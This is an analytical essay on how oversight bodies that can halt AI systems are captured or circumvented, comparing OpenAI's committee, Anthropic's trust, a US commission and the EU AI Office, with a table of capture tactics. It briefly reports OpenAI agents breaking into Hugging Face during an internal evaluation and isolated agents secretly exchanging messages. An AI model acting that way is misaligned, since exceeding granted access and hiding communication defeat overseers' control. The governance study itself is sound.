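Letting any one member stop the system makes the board hardest to capture, but it also makes mistaken halts hardest to prevent. Suppose each of five members has a 5% chance of wrongly calling for a halt in a given year and a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If they judge independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of a mistaken halt in a year | Chance of stopping a real danger |
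|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 99% |
| Two | 2% | 91% |
| Three | 0.1% | 68% |

On these invented figures, requiring two votes looks like a good compromise. It prevents about nine in ten of the mistaken halts that the one-vote rule allows, and the company would still have to replace three of the four members who want to stop the system to block a halt. In practice, members see the same reports and influence one another, so their mistakes tend to coincide, and requiring a second vote would prevent fewer mistaken halts than the table shows.

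The harm from a mistaken halt depends on what the system does. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents involving advanced AI models, warns that an emergency shutdown could cost lives or cause serious economic harm in some industries. A halt can also reach further than intended. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them had been public for three days, and it did not return worldwide until 1 July. Anthropic disputed the need for the order, arguing that the weakness that prompted it was narrow and already known.

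A stop available to everyone can fail through inaction as well as misuse. Perez illustrates this with a case from February 2026, when a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. Board members know one another and have a duty to act, so they are less likely than passers-by to leave the decision to someone else. But the 99% in the table is too high if each member expects a colleague to act first.

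Critch and Krueger suggest that letting any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown could reduce reckless behaviour, since a group willing to gamble with public safety for its own aims would need everyone else to tolerate the risk. They also point out that a member may hesitate to propose a shutdown if colleagues might reject it and a misaligned system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. A member who can act alone avoids that problem because the shutdown doesn't need colleagues' approval.

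However, they warn that overseers who disagree about whether a system is working properly might stop it so often that it becomes useless. They also worry that if a society depends heavily on an AI system, anyone who can shut it down without others' agreement can demand something in return for leaving it on. Requiring two votes to shut it down would force a blackmailer to find an accomplice.

Critch and Krueger would give such powers only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make access revocable if anyone suspected abuse. Revocable access is a sensible protection against blackmail, but it brings back the danger of a purge. If the operator decides what counts as suspected abuse, it can revoke the access of any member who is about to stop the system. Someone else would have to make that decision, and the member would have to keep the power until then. Critch and Krueger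 also conclude that the danger of blackmail is a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

### Courts as insurance against losing power

Voting rules affect how hard a body is to capture, but many governments that could capture their courts never try. A leading explanation is that they expect to lose power one day and want independent courts to protect them when they do. Political scientists call this the insurance theory.

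A simple version compares two outcomes. Let *p* be the chance that a ruler loses office, *G* the benefit of a captive court while he governs, and *H* the harm a captive court would do him in his rivals' hands. If his successor inherits whatever court he leaves, he should keep it independent when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If the benefit and the harm are equal, he needs to think defeat is more likely than not. If the harm is three times the benefit, perhaps because his rivals might imprison him, a chance of defeat above one in four is enough.

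The theory assumes that independent courts protect former rulers. *The Provision of Insurance?* (Epperly 2022) tested this with data on what happened to leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004. Leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment where courts were independent. This is a correlation, and countries with independent courts may also have less vengeful politicians.

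It is less clear that rulers act on this. Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, extends the theory to autocracies and argues that leaders at greater risk of losing office are more likely to tolerate or create independent courts. Gibler, Randazzo and Reid, in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, agree with earlier research that the theory explains too little before a country democratises. Boston, Carlson and colleagues, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, propose a different mechanism, in which competition within a legislature makes courts more independent in practice because they fill the gap left by lawmakers who cannot act effectively. Judges could then gain independence even if no ruler wanted the protection.

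*Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, argues that political competition weakens that independence in countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because weak rulers there need obedient courts more than strong ones do. The simple version of the insurance theory doesn't account for this because it assumes that the chance of defeat is fixed. If a captive court can help a ruler stay in office, he has most reason to capture it when he is in danger of losing. Chávez's coalition fits this account, since shortly before the recall vote that could have removed him, it forced out the judges who had ruled for the petition.

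Hungary shows both why the insurance theory makes sense and where it falls short. In 2026 Fidesz could not get the Constitutional Court to review its opponents' constitutional amendment, largely because of a change Fidesz itself had made in 2013. It had apparently not valued the insurance enough to keep it. In Poland, the Tribunal that PiS had captured gave the party another kind of insurance by helping to obstruct the next government. A ruling party that expects to lose may therefore prefer to leave loyal judges behind.

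### Whether the theory applies to a company

The insurance theory applies poorly to a company's management. A defeated politician still lives under the courts he leaves behind, and they may decide whether he goes to prison. A company's AI safety board has no further power over a chief executive once he is dismissed, and he relies on his contract and the ordinary courts in any dispute over his dismissal or pay. In the formula, *H* is close to zero, so even a high risk of dismissal gives him little reason to keep the board independent.

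An AI company's leader may still have some reason to preserve a strong board when he expects to lose control. A former executive who owns shares could lose money if his successor releases a dangerous system, and he faces the same physical risks as everyone else. A founder who expects investors to take control might also want a board that can restrain them. The founder's situation is the closest parallel to the politician's, but this reason applies mainly before he loses control. Once the investors have taken over, they have no such reason to preserve the board unless they expect to lose control themselves.

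Competition between companies may give managers more reason to want control of the board. They usually worry less about a rival team taking over their company than about another company overtaking it. A halt hurts them most when they are falling behind, so that is when they would most want an obedient board. This resembles the argument in *Judges and Politicians* about weak rulers, although a company that is far ahead may also dislike being stopped.

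Companies could create a stronger incentive by giving one another some control. Critch and Krueger imagine two institutions, Alpha and Beta, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses the technology, and Beta does the same for Alpha. If Alpha then took that control away, Beta could retaliate, so each would have an immediate reason to respect the arrangement. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing and neither expects to gain a decisive lead by breaking the agreement first. Competition law might also restrict such agreements, since companies that control one another's products could use that power to keep others out of the market.

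The theory applies better to a public agency that can halt AI systems. A governing party that packs the agency may later be in opposition while its rivals decide which systems keep running, including those the state uses. This risk gives the party the same reason to protect the agency as to protect a court, provided it believes its rivals would also leave the agency alone.

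## Which tactics the rules of AI oversight bodies allow

To take control of an oversight body without breaking its rules, someone needs a rule that lets them change its members, powers or resources. The rules for courts are in constitutions and statutes that anyone can read, but many of the rules for AI oversight bodies are in corporate charters, agreements with state officials and private contracts. Some of these are unpublished, so people outside the company can't tell whether the rules allow several of the tactics.

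### Four bodies with power over AI systems

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It took this form in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) records California's terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's.

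The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests.

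Some of the committee's most important rules are secret. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had opposed the original plan, says that a non-public document from September 2024 apparently defines the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain's follow-up report (2026) adds that OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. The agreement under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources is also unpublished.

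Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot order a halt itself, but its trustees choose members of the company's board, which can overrule or dismiss the managers. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) reports that the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and that the company designed the trust to gain power over time. *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) reports that a supermajority of investors can remove the people who guard the mission, but does not give the threshold.

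No US federal agency has a general power to stop AI systems. Perez notes that Congress has passed no law granting one, and that an executive order of June 2026 expressly declined to create a licensing requirement for new models. State AI laws require reports and assessments but give nobody the power to halt a system. The government relied on export controls when it suspended access to two of Anthropic's models that month, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request under a voluntary agreement. The closest available test of the tactics is therefore to apply them to a hypothetical AI commission modelled on existing agencies.

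Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission acts through its AI Office, a department of officials with no voting members. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven.

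### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Until 2026, the obvious way to protect an American AI commission would have been to copy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Roosevelt ignored that limit when he fired Commissioner William Humphrey. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, decided in May 1935 on the same day as the Brooklyn poultry case. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members did not have to answer to the president.

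President Trump began his second term with three Democrats and two Republicans on the FTC. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which would have left the commission split two to two. In March 2025 Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the law. Because the two commissioners left were both Republicans, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) recounts, he had turned a tie into a majority without appointing anyone.

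Slaughter won in the lower courts, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must answer for how his subordinates use it and must therefore be able to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, enforces them against businesses and sues on behalf of the United States, and the Court considered all of this executive work. The Court also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

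The ruling formally covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that dozens of agencies have similar removal protections, which now look precarious. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections for governors of the central bank, the Federal Reserve, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove officials appointed by agency heads. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and predicted chaos for lower courts and agencies.

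#### What the ruling means for an AI commission

If an AI commission could order a company to halt a model, the president could probably dismiss its members for refusing to let a system run. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and a halt order would do that. A new commission could not easily claim the Federal Reserve's exception, which rests on a tradition going back to the early national banks. The Court left room to protect members of a body that exercises no executive power, such as one that only studies incidents and gives advice, but such a body could not order a halt.

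Congress still has some options, including the quorum rules and supermajority votes that the Congressional Research Service mentions. A supermajority rule could make the president's party get at least one vote from the other party, because most commissions give the president's party only a bare majority of seats. But that works only while the other party has members on the commission, and the president can now dismiss them all. If the law required a supermajority of all seats, including vacant ones, those dismissals would leave the commission unable to order a halt.

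Quorum rules carry the same risk. In January 2025, Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions. This left the board with two members, and it needs three to decide cases. Apart from brief periods when courts reinstated her, the board had no quorum until the Senate confirmed two new members that December. In the meantime, an employer who had lost before one of the agency's judges could delay the outcome by appealing to the board. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, also lost its quorum through removals in January 2025 and regained it in October.

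Trump needed nobody's consent to remove these officials, but he needed the Senate's consent to replace them. Under the ruling, a president can therefore empty a commission more easily and quickly than he can fill it with allies. Congress could avoid this by letting a federal judge order the halt, because the ruling does not affect judges with life tenure. But if only the government could request the order, the president could still prevent a halt by not requesting one.

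### Changing the members

OpenAI's managers cannot appoint anyone to the Safety and Security Committee, but the Foundation's board can. All of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required that the chair not sit on the company's board, and that a second Foundation director also stay off it by late October 2026. When Not For Private Gain reported in September, OpenAI had not named that second director, but it had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

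The published conditions don't fix the committee's size or its members' terms, or protect members from removal. If the unpublished documents don't either, the Foundation's board could add allies, leave a critic's seat empty or remove a member after an unwelcome vote. It could presumably also replace Kolter as chair, as long as the successor was not on the company's board. The one protected seat gives the committee an informed outsider, but the other members can outvote him.

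A new conflict-of-interest rule would be a more discreet way to change the membership, much like the retirement ages that removed judges in Hungary and Poland. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. Not For Private Gain describes a possible conflict for Vélez and Vince because both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation could remove a critic without naming anyone by adopting a rule that disqualified people who advise safety groups but not the heads of customer companies.

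The company's directors have more protection than the committee's members. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In November 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the common shares. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have had to vote for it. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, that figure would fall to about 78%.

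Even if shareholders removed directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements, which makes it hard for investors to capture the company's board. But as Not For Private Gain points out, if most Foundation directors are loyal to the company, the appointment power mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Judicial protections likewise shield the judges on a packed court.

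At Anthropic, the most clearly available tactic is removal by a supermajority of investors. Adding other directors to the company's board might also dilute the trust's influence, depending on how the company's charter fixes the number of seats. In the United States, a president cannot add seats to a commission without a new law, but can leave seats empty. The Senate can also keep seats empty by not confirming nominees, which has the same effect as a Polish president's refusal to hear an oath. The EU's AI Office has no seats to pack, so the Commission would have to leave posts vacant or move officials to other work.

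### Changing the powers, staff and information

A committee can lose its power without losing any members if the company decides that fewer questions fall under the committee's authority. The attorneys general required OpenAI's committee to have powers consistent with its practice before the restructuring, and their definition of safety and security issues covers everything the committee's members do in that role. This definition is somewhat circular, since it protects whatever the committee decides but does not specify which matters the company must bring to the committee. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it reads the phrase.

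The word "release" leaves another gap. The conditions describe the committee's strongest power as halting the release of models or AI systems, and a company could argue that training a model, testing it or using it internally is not a release. That argument might fail, because the committee also oversees development and can require other safeguards. But the published text leaves unclear how much power the committee has over internal activity. This matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were running in an internal evaluation.

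In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower set of safety rules, the Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote these to comply with Californian and EU law, and they mostly cover models deployed outside the company. Its broader Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally, and requires it to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework. Not For Private Gain cites this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the promises that appear only in the broader one. OpenAI had not withdrawn those promises, and it did pause some work when its Astra model approached the critical level for cyber capabilities.

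Cutting staff is probably easier than cutting formal powers. The conditions require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources its mission reasonably needs. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and rated this condition "potentially noncompliant". The committee's chair must also receive all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything they receive on safety. But part-time directors without staff cannot check much of what a company with thousands of employees tells them.

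American agencies are exposed to the same tactic. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the executive branch has cut staff, reduced some agencies to the minimum their statutes require, and reclassified career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. A president who did this to an AI commission could leave its members in place and remove the engineers who would tell them when a system was dangerous. The European Commission decides how many specialists the AI Office hires.

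If the statute fixed the number of votes needed for a halt, raising that number would require an act of Congress. OpenAI has not published its committee's voting rule, so a change from a majority to unanimity could go unnoticed. If the attorneys general heard about the change, they might object that it broke with past practice.

### Getting around the body

OpenAI's for-profit company could not lawfully ignore an order from the committee. The Foundation could dismiss the directors responsible, and the attorneys general could go to court. But most of the people who would have to dismiss these directors are the directors themselves, which weakens the threat of dismissal. Anthropic's trust does not issue halt orders, so the company's managers would instead have to defy their own board, which can dismiss them.

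A developer that refused a request from the European Commission under Article 93 of the EU AI Act would risk a fine. In the United States, a company that defied a federal commission's order to halt an AI system would normally face a lawsuit. But a president who wanted the system to run would not need to ignore the order, because he could replace the commissioners and have the new ones withdraw it.

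Moving the work elsewhere is harder to prevent. The committee oversees OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, so moving work to a controlled subsidiary would not avoid oversight, but moving it to an independent partner might. Since the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude artificial general intelligence. If Microsoft released a system built on that technology, the committee might be unable to halt it. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to sell or merge material assets, so the Foundation could block a wholesale transfer but perhaps not a licence.

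Governments can also transfer oversight powers instead of moving the work being overseen. Congress could break up an AI commission and spread its powers among other agencies. The European Commission can reorganise its departments, but it would keep the legal power. An AI developer cannot avoid EU law just by moving abroad, because the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

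The table gives a verdict for each tactic, with the rule behind it and the level of confidence in brackets. "Allowed" means that no known rule prevents the tactic. The actors are OpenAI's managers and the directors allied with them, Anthropic's managers and investors, an American president with allies in the Senate, and the leaders of the European Commission. A regulated company can also be the actor when the tactic is ignoring an order or moving the work.

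| Tactic | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | A US AI commission | The EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding members | Allowed: no published limit on size (medium) | Unclear: depends on the charter's rule on board size (low) | Barred without a new statute (high) | Does not apply: no voting members (high) |
| Leaving seats empty | Allowed, except for the chair (medium) | Unclear (low) | Allowed: president or Senate can delay (high) | Allowed: Commission can leave posts vacant (medium) |
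| New age, term or conflict rules | Allowed: no published rule against them (low) | Unclear (low) | Barred without a new statute, but unnecessary (high) | Limited by EU staff rules (low) |
| Removal | Allowed: no published protection (medium) | Allowed with an investor supermajority (medium) | Allowed: president can dismiss at will (high) | Allowed: Commission can reassign officials (low) |
| Refusing to seat appointees | Little scope: the Foundation's board appoints and seats members itself (medium) | Unclear (low) | Allowed: Senate can refuse consent (high) | Does not apply (high) |
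| Raising the voting threshold | Unclear: voting rule unpublished (low) | Unclear (low) | Barred if the statute fixes it (medium) | Does not apply (high) |
| Narrowing what counts as safety | Barred, but hard to detect (medium) | Little use: directors oversee all business (medium) | Limited: courts can review (medium) | Limited: EU courts can review (medium) |
| Withholding staff or information | Barred, but the agreement is unpublished (medium) | Unclear (low) | Staff cuts allowed down to the statutory minimum (high) | Staff limits allowed: Commission decides (medium) |
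| Ignoring an order | Barred: attorneys general can sue (medium) | Does not apply: the trust gives no orders (medium) | Barred for companies, but new commissioners can withdraw it (medium) | Barred: developer risks a fine (medium) |
| Moving the work | Barred within controlled affiliates, possible through partners (medium) | Unclear (low) | Congress can transfer the powers (high) | Commission can reorganise, but developers cannot escape by moving abroad (medium) |

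The US commission has the clearest rules, and its members have the least protection against removal. OpenAI's committee has strong formal powers, but most of the people who could weaken it are the directors it is supposed to check. Many entries for Anthropic are unclear because outside accounts give few details of the trust's rules, so these entries don't show whether the trust is weak or strong.

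### The attorneys general and the European courts

Judges in Hungary and Poland could seek help from two European courts outside their governments' control, and OpenAI's committee can similarly turn to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, for example by releasing a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

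The attorneys general can act earlier than the European courts, which could not help Hungary's judges before they were dismissed. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or an amendment that reduces the Foundation's special voting rights. They can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the proposal. Senior company executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

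But the notice covers the tactics that are least likely to be used. That list does not require OpenAI to warn anyone before the Foundation's board replaces a committee member, enlarges the committee or changes its voting rule. Delaware's summary refers more broadly to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a purge of the committee, but OpenAI could easily argue that a single replacement is not significant. The attorneys general might not learn of it until the next regular meeting, months later.

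The EU could fine Poland and withhold funds. None of the conditions that Not For Private Gain lists sets a penalty of that kind, so the attorneys general would have to ask a court for a remedy. Both are elected, and a successor who wanted to attract AI companies could do less to enforce the conditions. The attorneys general had the most influence before October 2025, while OpenAI wanted their agreement. They may regain some if OpenAI goes public, as it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner, and needs to change the Foundation's rights.

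This protection probably does not extend to Anthropic, because attorneys general mainly oversee charities and no charity controls the company. The outside court for an American AI commission has already ruled in the president's favour. The EU's AI Office is in a better position because EU governments can take the Commission to court if it fails to take an action the law requires, though such a case would take far longer than an AI emergency.

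### Where the comparison with courts is weak

Parliaments have to pass a law, usually in public, to change a court. Fidesz and PiS both had to act in full view of the opposition and the press. A company's directors can change a committee by signing a paper. The September 2024 document that apparently defines the powers of OpenAI's committee is a "unanimous written consent", the form directors use to decide without a meeting. The conditions of 2025 now limit such changes, but only those that conflict with them. A private body is therefore quicker to capture than a court, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

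A court also hears from opposing parties, each with a reason to point out what the other leaves out, while an AI oversight committee hears mostly from the company. Caputo wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send to the leadership and the board. OpenAI's leadership, apparently meaning the chief executive, appointed the group's members, and no published rule protected them from removal. A chief executive could therefore control what the board knew by replacing the group's members, without changing who sat on the board.

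According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, even an independent committee could not have halted the tests over the problem.

AI emergencies can also unfold faster than any board can act. OpenAI told Congress in September 2026 that its engineers have 30 minutes to check whether a safety alert is real (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). Goryachev points out that this covers only the checking, and that OpenAI has not said how long the whole process takes, from alert to shutdown. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its public model in the export-control case in June. A committee that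 needs a day to assemble can only review such decisions afterwards.

OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Whoever sets the conditions that trigger a shutdown would hold much of the correction authority. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could raise the trigger point without changing who sits on the oversight body, so the body would need a say in those settings in advance. Proposals for a public authority that can act quickly tend to rely on one person. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the president can dismiss, order a shutdown after certain incidents.

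In some cases the membership of the body may not matter, because even an independent body cannot halt a system that its engineers have no means of stopping. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic, informational and societal harms. It was mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. These proportions are rough because they depend on public incident reports and the two models' judgment.

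### The case against boards that nobody can remove

Protecting an oversight body from removal has drawbacks. In a paper summarised by Governance Intelligence, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have handed power to "self-appointed mission guardians", who decide how much profit to give up for a social goal. Fried and Reiter worry that such boards will overreach, costing investors money and damaging the mission too, whereas critics had mostly worried that the boards would give in to investors. They call this danger of overreach "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company whose independent board fell out with its owner, Unilever. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023.

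The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* had a similar concern about government. It argued that officials the president cannot dismiss are not really independent, because they often become more subservient to Congress, and that voters cannot tell whom to hold responsible. The argument is strongest for bodies with broad powers. An AI committee that can only halt systems has less room to abuse its position than the FTC, which can make rules for much of the economy. But a mistaken halt can still be very expensive, and members who cannot lose their posts have less reason to be careful.

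Fried and Reiter point to Anthropic's arrangement as a partial answer. They call the investors' power to override the trust a "kill switch" because it limits the damage an unreasonable trustee could do. They acknowledge that it may also make the trust less effective at pursuing safety. The objection is that investors who stand to lose money from a halt can overrule the trustees whose job is to impose one. A supermajority requirement makes the power harder to use, but how much harder depends on who owns the shares. If removal takes 80% of the votes, holders of just over 20% can protect the trustees, but the threshold is not much of an obstacle if most of the shares belong to a few funds that all want the product released.

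In 2024, Caputo proposed giving the safety teams inside AI companies some of the protections that independent agencies have, which would leave the decision to people with less of a stake in it. The board would ratify the teams' appointments, their members would be protected from removal, and their money would come from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, would gain from growth, because it holds a warrant for additional shares that pays out if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed.

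The Supreme Court has since ruled out one of Caputo's models, the FTC, for government bodies. But the ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, which do not apply inside a company. OpenAI or Anthropic can still promise that nobody will remove an overseer without good cause, a promise that Congress can probably no longer make to members of an AI commission with power to halt a system. For the promise to answer Fried and Reiter, someone must be able to establish good cause. This could be an arbitrator or a court, but should not be the company's managers or its largest investors. Any halt the overseer had already ordered could stay in force until the case was decided or a successor had reviewed the halt, so that nobody could restart a system just by starting proceedings against the person who stopped it.

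## What happened when company oversight bodies were tested

Companies have dissolved their oversight boards, worked around them and pressed members to resign, mostly without breaking a rule. Outsiders know enough about five such bodies to compare them. Two belonged to OpenAI, one to Google, one to the police-equipment maker Axon and one to the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. As far as the public record shows, only OpenAI's current committee has delayed the release of an AI model.

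### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI and chose its own members. Investors had put billions of dollars into a subsidiary but had no vote on the board. The directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon afterwards, the three outsiders had come to think Altman was too difficult to govern but needed a fourth vote. On 17 November Sutskever voted with them, and the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and removed Brockman as its chair.

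Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive.

Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, left the board. D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The change took five days and did not require new rules. Directors still chose other directors, investors still had no vote, and the four could lawfully have refused to leave. If the board were a court, this would count as swapping.

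Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In May, six months after the old board dismissed him, he became one of the first four members of the board's new Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024), where he helped oversee the safety of his own company's work. He stepped down from the committee later that year, which people saw as giving it more independence, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. By September 2026, D'Angelo was the only one of the committee's original members still on the board.

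#### Was the board overpowered, or did it fail to explain itself?

Many people think investors and staff overpowered a legitimate check. Second Thoughts compares Altman's dismissal to pressing an emergency stop button, and says the button worked but the board came under pressure to "unpush" it. Senior employees stood to receive multi-million-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without him. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor whose article Board Agenda summarised in December 2023, concluded that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. He added that nobody had yet designed a company structure that reliably held back the profit motive.

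The staff's threat to leave was powerful because they could have continued the work at Microsoft. Second Thoughts points out that Microsoft already ran its own services based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so OpenAI could not have shut the model down everywhere by itself. If most of the staff had left, the board would have kept full legal authority over OpenAI but lost its authority over the people doing the research.

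Others blame the board. One reader commented that the essay had the story backwards, because people at first assumed Altman had done something bad and turned on the board only when it gave no real reason. The essay itself says the board acted hastily and failed to explain itself convincingly. It also quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded from interviews with both sides that the dispute was about control, not safety. A law firm hired by the new board reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, finding that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its authority, but that his conduct had not made his removal necessary.

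Two of the former directors have since described their reasons. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 for *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenged the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

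Both were defending their own conduct, so their accounts don't prove the accusations. But the accounts make it hard to argue that the board had no reasons. They also make its failure to explain itself at the time look like a worse mistake, because it had a long document to draw on and published only one vague sentence. A constitutional court publishes its reasons with its ruling so that people who dislike the result can see the argument, whereas the old board asked hundreds of employees to accept a large financial loss without telling them why.

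The two explanations are compatible. Staff and investors had strong financial reasons to resist the board whatever it said, but the board might have kept some of them on its side by explaining its decision convincingly. If even half the staff had stayed, Microsoft's offer would have been much less of a threat.

The episode tested the board's power to dismiss a chief executive, so it is only indirect evidence about shutting down an AI system. The board did not order anyone to stop a model, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. The board's defeat may still have hurt safety. Governance Intelligence reports that several prominent AI safety researchers later left the company, which is the kind of damage Fried and Reiter expect from an overreaching board.

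### Ben & Jerry's and the sale of a disputed business

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and integrity. The board largely chose its own members, and investors had no direct control over it. According to Governance Intelligence, the board's disagreements with Unilever stayed mostly private for about twenty years.

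In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Several US state pension funds sold their investments in its parent company, Unilever, and lawsuits followed. Fried and Reiter say the dispute contributed to Unilever losing billions of dollars in market value. That figure is hard to check because Unilever also faced rising costs and an unpopular takeover bid in the same period.

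Unilever got its way without replacing the board. In 2022 it sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the local licensee, who kept selling there and in the territories. The board sued, a federal judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December. The board kept its seats and formal powers, but the business it had objected to now belonged to the licensee.

A later owner did change the board's membership. In December 2025 the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever had spun off, introduced governance rules that included a nine-year limit on directors' service, and the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her seat under them. The retirement ages for judges in Hungary and Poland worked in much the same way. Companies often limit directors' terms for good reasons, and Magnum presented the rules as an improvement in governance. But the change came after years of open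 conflict with the board, and it removed the person who had led the board's side.

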